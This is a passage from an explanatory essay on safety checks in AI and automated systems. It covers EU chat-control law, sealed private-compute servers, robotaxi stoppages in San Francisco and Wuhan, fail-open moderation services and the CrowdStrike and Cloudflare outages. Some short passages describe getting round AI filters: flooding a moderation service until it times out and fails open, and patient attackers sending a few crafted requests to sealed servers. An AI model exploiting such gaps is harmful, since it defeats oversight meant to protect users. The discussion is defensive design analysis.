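The first is a temporary law that lets companies voluntarily search messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do this. In March 2026 the European Parliament refused to extend an earlier version, which lapsed in April. Parliament voted on a replacement in July. More members voted against it (314) than for it (276), but blocking it required 361 votes, according to the count quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with updates through 2026. The replacement lasts until 3 April 2028.

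The second is the permanent law, which the Parliament, the member states and the European Commission are still negotiating. The Commission's original 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages too. In late 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning of encrypted messages from their position. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed that change but objected to other parts of the text. By June 2026 the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law.

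That agreement now looks less secure. A draft from the Irish government, which chairs the member states' talks, leaked on 1 December. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the draft removes the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's phones before encryption. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December this was far from certain. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force.

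They also disagree about what companies may look for. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches aimed at specific users and limited to known images. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament also insists on a judge's permission.

Child-rights groups want a permanent legal basis that covers every form of abuse, including grooming. Matching known images can't find a child whose abuse has only just begun, or interrupt an adult who is still trying to win a child's trust. During the negotiations, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty was why only some companies search on a large scale throughout the EU.

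Privacy advocates object to searching people whom nobody suspects. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reported on 1 December, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. The association would allow searches only with concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and wants protection for what clients tell their lawyers.

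The base-rate arithmetic supports the Parliament's caution about scanning for grooming and new images more than its caution about scanning for known ones. Matching known images makes few mistakes, so the objection to it is mostly one of principle. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *Chat Control 2* that companies scanning under the temporary law must publish their hits, error rates and false positives from 1 February 2027, which may provide better evidence.

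### What the UK wants from phone makers

The UK's planned law would have phones stop children from taking, sending or seeing nude pictures, whereas the EU rules are meant to find people who share abuse material. The UK government wants the blocking filter on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything. Only an adult who had passed a "robust age-assurance process" could turn it off. The government would reconsider the law if the companies introduced such a filter themselves.

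The government points to a steep rise in sexual extortion. An Internet Watch Foundation service that helps children get their pictures taken down received 19 reports of it in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from more children learning about the service, but the charity also recorded more such reports in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning. The published principles require phones to block pictures and don't mention reporting them to anyone. A mistaken block on a teenager's holiday photo would be annoying, but no stranger would need to see the photo.

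Adults would give up some privacy, though, because anyone who wanted to take or view a nude picture would have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. How much that reveals depends on who runs the age check and what data they keep, and the principles don't settle either point. The worry about expansion also applies here. If the law required a classifier on every phone's camera, a later government that wanted reports of what it detected would need only a change in the law and a software update.

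### A server that its operator can't look into

A phone's guard model may be too weak for a difficult case, but sending the case to an ordinary server exposes its contents to the company that runs it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are meant to avoid this tradeoff. Their servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, but they are designed to prevent the companies' own staff from reading it.

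In the design Apple described in 2024, a security chip measures a server's software when the server starts and signs the result. The phone verifies this attestation before it sends anything. It also looks for the software in a public log of every version Apple has approved, and refuses to send the request if it isn't there. Nobody can remove an entry from the log unnoticed, so Apple couldn't secretly prepare a special version to spy on one person.

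The phone then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has verified can read it. The outside relay and the one-time token keep the user's identity separate from the request. They also make it hard for an attacker who has taken over one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

The server answers the request and then deletes it. It discards its storage key each time it restarts, which makes anything left on its disk unreadable. Administrators can't log in remotely, even during a fault. Only the types of log entries and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

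Finally, Apple provides tools for running the published server software on a Mac and pays researchers who find flaws. This outside scrutiny matters a lot because attestation can prove which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes. Much of the software is compiled code, which takes longer to study than source code.

Google's system follows a similar sequence and discards the user's data when the session ends. In 2025 the security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found a timing flaw that could reveal who had sent a request under some conditions. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group concluded that the design protects users well against a malicious employee, but not if Google as an organisation decided to access the data.

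Apple's users depend on the company in a similar way, because it designs the chips and writes the software that they verify. The public log would make cheating risky, since it leaves evidence that researchers could find. This protects users much better than a written privacy policy would, though not as well as never sending the data.

### Finding misuse without logs

A sealed server can still filter, as the developer with the shipwreck articles discovered, but the company can no longer link requests to each other or review them later.

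Anthropic's 30-day retention rule serves these purposes. Apple doesn't yet use the credential in each encrypted request to act on abuse, so it relies mostly on limiting how many requests a device sends. This limit should stop someone who sends thousands of requests a day, but not someone who sends five carefully chosen ones.

Failures are also harder to investigate. If a sealed server gives someone dangerous advice, the company has no copy of the conversation and may hear about it only if the user or a journalist reports it. Engineers can send the same prompt again, but the model may answer differently. Apple asked developers on its forum to submit examples of false refusals. Developers have a reason to do this because they want their apps to work, but someone who has just got round a filter won't report it.

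A sealed server could release daily totals of what its filters flagged, without any of the text. If flags for one category suddenly fell to zero, engineers would know that a filter had probably failed. They couldn't tell from the totals who caused a rise, and very small totals could identify an individual.

Another option, adapted from Apple's 2021 plan, is for the server to attach an encrypted voucher to every flagged request. The company could open the vouchers only after one account had collected, say, ten. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of requests, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests would average half a false flag. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching ten would be about 2 in 10 billion.

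The errors wouldn't be independent, though. A toxicologist often asks about poisons, and if the filter flagged one in 20 of those questions, they would reach ten flags after about 200. Photo matching largely avoids this problem because an innocent person's hobbies don't make their photos match the list. Opening vouchers for conversations would expose people in some jobs far more than people in others, and it would revive the argument over who decides what goes on the list.

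Nobody has published figures on how much misuse a company misses when it keeps no records, and Apple can't count misuse it never sees. The missed misuse probably matters little for a service that summarises email, since a person who wanted help with a weapon would look for a more capable model. It could be serious for the strongest models, which a single patient attacker might use to do great harm. Anthropic's retention rule applies on other companies' platforms too, so a cloud service that kept no records couldn't offer Anthropic's strongest models unless Anthropic made an exception.

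## What happens when the connection or the check fails

A phone or car that relies on a remote check needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. The rule matters little if the main model runs on the same server as the check, since losing the connection cuts off the model too, but much more if the device can act alone, like a car in traffic or a phone with its own model. Local checks keep working without a connection, but one faulty update can break them on every device at once.

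### The backlog in San Francisco

When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars at first crossed most junctions where the traffic signals were out without help. By evening, their requests for confirmation had overloaded the remote staff, and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo's Chinmay Jain gave this account at a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

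Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. The company had first withheld the stoppage count as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator of only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

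The backup telephone hotline for emergency crews failed at the same time. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored the hearing, contrasted this with the 30 seconds the law allows.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its present scale. Its plan to send the cars information about outages is sensible, because hundreds of them were in effect requesting the same confirmation, which one person could have given for all of them. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. The information might therefore not reach every car that needs it, so the cars still have to be able to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without it.

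Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says Waymo took the cars off the road after he called its chief executive.

Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company hadn't paused at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That only partly answers Koopman, since Waymo could have refused new bookings while the cars finished their trips. Jain added that the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic. Koopman's distinction between software and management is a little too sharp, though, because Waymo had designed the software to ask for help at junctions that the cars could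 often cross alone, and it is now changing that software.

Waymo has since become quicker to pause its service. On 18 November 2026, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Five days later, it paused before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, but nobody can book a ride during a pause.

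### How the wait grows

Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants can then handle 140 requests a minute. If each of its roughly 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and the assistants are busy about a third of the time. If each car asks about every 21 minutes, the assistants are at their limit.

Above 140 requests a minute, the wait never settles at an average. It keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts:

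requests waiting = (requests arriving per minute − 140) × minutes since the surge began

wait for the newest request, in minutes = requests waiting ÷ 140

| Requests per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the newest | Waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 0.7 min | 200 | 1.4 min |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 min | 1,200 | 8.6 min |
| 280 | 1,400 | 10 min | 2,800 | 20 min |

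The backlog also outlasts the surge. If 200 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes and the rate then falls to 100, the staff shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another half hour to clear it.

A car that is already waiting has little reason to ask again, so the queue can't grow much longer than the number of cars. Even if all 800 or so cars in the affected part of San Francisco had asked at once, the last would have waited less than six minutes at 30 seconds per request. If the queue caused the longest delays, at least one assumption in this calculation is too optimistic. Requests may have taken longer, for example, and at two minutes each, the last of 800 cars would wait 23 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't work out which assumption is wrong.

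The order in which remote assistants answer requests may also matter. Smith noticed pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another, and suggests that a poor system for assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" on top of those caused by a lack of staff. An assistant who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until somebody has freed the first. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a triage system.

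Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive. In this example, keeping up with 280 requests a minute takes 140 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Halving the number of requests has the same effect on the queue and also helps when the connection is poor.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind.

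*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey. Lu was on an elevated section of a ring road and stayed inside because of the traffic, even though the doors opened. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time. That passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

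The police blamed a "system failure", which could describe almost any fault, and said they were still investigating the cause. Passengers received more specific but inconsistent explanations. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded voice mentioned a "network issue". Another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but a customer service agent told them the network had failed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

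Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, because a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. The "network issue" message supports this. But experts also suspected lost cellular service in San Francisco, and Waymo later gave a different explanation. A server that was running but returning errors could also have stopped the Wuhan cars, and a passenger might have seen the same message.

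Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. By 5 September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, although it had been carrying passengers again in three outlying districts since early August. Some Chinese articles describe a lost cloud connection as the established cause, but Baidu hasn't confirmed that.

The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new licences for driverless taxis, stopping companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, and calling for a review (Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026)). The suspension lasted several months, and San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that it had ended.

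A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, is more specific about what cars must do. When communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own systems must carry out a reasonable response and can't leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the stoppage. The rule would address the fault Zhu suspects, unless regulators accept stopping in a traffic lane as "reasonable".

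### Why a safe stop can become unsafe

Stopping is often a good response when a single car can't determine how to proceed. Other drivers can steer round it, a remote assistant has time to help, and a recovery crew can collect it. All three depend on the rest of the fleet working normally. Suppose a company has five recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car. A crew can clear one stranded car in 30 minutes, but clearing 100 would take all five crews ten hours. An ambulance can usually avoid one blocked junction, but a hundred stopped cars may block the alternative routes too.

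Koopman worries that thousands of driverless cars might stop during an earthquake, just when rescuers need the roads. A designer who tests one car at a time can therefore underestimate the danger.

The definition of a safe stop, or "minimal risk condition", is part of the problem. Smith has argued for four years that it needs a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a car arguably isn't level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Level 4 means a car can handle most conditions without a person ready to take over.

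Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency-call system finally responded. So the car could apparently still move, and it had somewhere to go. Zhu said cars in this situation should ideally pull over by themselves, as Aurora's trucks can.

The local rule could also respond to a missing answer differently depending on where the car is. On an elevated road with no hard shoulder, continuing slowly to the next exit may be safer than stopping. The car would need enough of its map and driving software on board to get there. Engineers should test this response by cutting the connection to many cars at once.

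### A moderation service that times out

Text checks have a similar problem when an app sends a message to a moderation service and gets no reply. The app can fail open and deliver the message unchecked, or fail closed and block it.

Microsoft runs a filter on prompts and responses for the language models it hosts, and the filter fails open. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The app receives the usual success code, with an error message in the part of the reply that normally contains the filter's results. If the developer hasn't written code to check for that message, the app may show users unfiltered text without the developer knowing. The model's refusal training still provides some protection.

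In November 2025, OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies use to check text, returned more errors than usual for about 36 hours (OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025)). Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) records another incident on 23 April 2026, with errors and slow answers for a little over an hour. OpenAI resolved it by adding capacity, which suggests that the service was overloaded, as Waymo's assistants were.

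OpenAI didn't publish the share of requests that failed in November. Suppose it was one in ten, and that an app handled 150,000 messages in those 36 hours, of which 1 per cent were harmful. Then 15,000 messages would go unchecked. Failing open would deliver 150 harmful ones, and failing closed would block 14,850 harmless ones. Retrying each failed request once would help if the failures were random, but if the service is overloaded, the extra requests add to the load.

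Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on how much harm a miss would do. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, an engineer's blog post, recommends deciding separately for each check and writing the decision down, because most teams find out which way their checks fail only during an outage. In its examples, a jailbreak filter should fail closed if the model can issue refunds, and a filter that removes personal details from answers should probably fail open. The second example is debatable, since nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it.

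Failing open also means that an attacker who floods a moderation service with requests until it times out can then send a message it would have blocked. A filter meant to stop determined attackers should therefore usually fail closed, even though the same flood could then shut down the app.

If the server's guard model doesn't respond, the device can fall back on its own smaller guard model and block the riskiest actions until the connection returns. An assistant could still summarise messages, for example, but not send money. The user gets a worse service for a while and the smaller model will miss more problems, but this is better than running the assistant without a check or shutting it down.

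### One faulty file on every machine

A check that runs on the device doesn't depend on the connection, but the device still depends on whoever writes the check's rules. Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike, runs on customers' computers and blocks attacks. CrowdStrike sends it new rules over the internet so it can recognise new kinds of attack without a full software update.

On 19 July 2024, one of these rule files crashed computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of rule listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the company's tests accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. When a new rule required a particular value, the software tried to read the missing item. Because this software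 runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

The update knocked about 8.5 million Windows devices offline, according to Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025). Linux and Mac computers didn't use the file and kept working (CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*). Ten days later, about 99 per cent of installations of the affected kind were online again. Such a fault can be slow to repair because a computer that crashes during startup may not stay on long enough to download the fix.

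Running checks locally protects against a shared failure only if the devices don't all install the same file at the same time. Suppose the checks on a million devices each fail for one hour a year. If the failures come at random times, about 114 devices are without a check at any moment. If one faulty update causes all the failures, the average over the year is the same, but all million checks fail in the same hour and nobody has a working device to switch to.

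Servers have this problem too. The internet company Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a person or a program. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update sent every machine in its network a file that normally had about 60 entries but now had more than the limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) found that its newer software crashed and showed visitors an error page. The older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected programs would have turned many real people away.

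Someone planning only for missing answers could easily overlook the older software's failure. An app that receives a verdict would not trigger its fail-open or fail-closed rule, even if the verdict is nonsense. It would need a separate alarm to catch a problem such as every visitor suddenly receiving the same score.

Cloudflare's own security checks also slowed the repair. The company admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that the checks kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare check that was also down. A check that fails closed therefore needs a separate way in for the people who have to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff.

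Another security company, SentinelOne, had the opposite failure in May 2025. Its servers went down for hours, but the software on customers' computers continued to block attacks, according to SentinelOne (2025). This is good evidence for keeping the blocking on the device. However, customers' security teams lost access to the console they use to see what the software has blocked and to respond. They couldn't investigate doubtful cases, so customers had to rely on the local software's judgement.

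### Devices with old rules

CrowdStrike now releases each new rule file in stages and lets customers choose when to install it. If the July 2024 file had gone first to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million devices it crashed, it would have crashed 85,000, and the company could have stopped the release. But if a company waits six hours after each of two early stages, most devices get an urgent rule 12 hours late, and attackers may exploit the delay.

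Cloudflare made a similar change to its network. A machine that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one, which the company calls failing stale. If there is no last good file, the machine fails open or closed, depending on the product. Cloudflare chose to fail open for the model that detects automated visitors, because it considers some unwanted traffic better than an unreachable website.

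Using safety rules that are a few hours out of date is usually harmless, but a device can fall much further behind if its owner postpones updates or leaves it in a drawer, or if its maker stops supporting it. Nothing looks wrong to the user, because the check still runs and flags things.

How much an outdated rule matters depends on what it covers. A car's rule for dark junctions stays valid for years. An old list of known abuse images still matches every picture on it but misses those catalogued since. A list of voter registration deadlines becomes wrong on a particular day, after which a filter that relies on it could block correct information and approve false information. Time-sensitive rules like this need an expiry date. Once the deadline list has expired, the app should send people to the election office instead of judging the answer itself.

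Users restricted by a check may refuse new rules because they prefer the old ones. A server can use attestation to reject requests from outdated devices. This also blocks honest users who have been offline, so the server should let them update and try again.

A car should check that its rules are current before it sets off. If they have expired, it can stay parked until it has the new ones. If they expire during a trip, it can normally finish the trip and update afterwards. An urgent safety fault may justify ending the trip sooner, but the car should still drive to a safe place before it stops.
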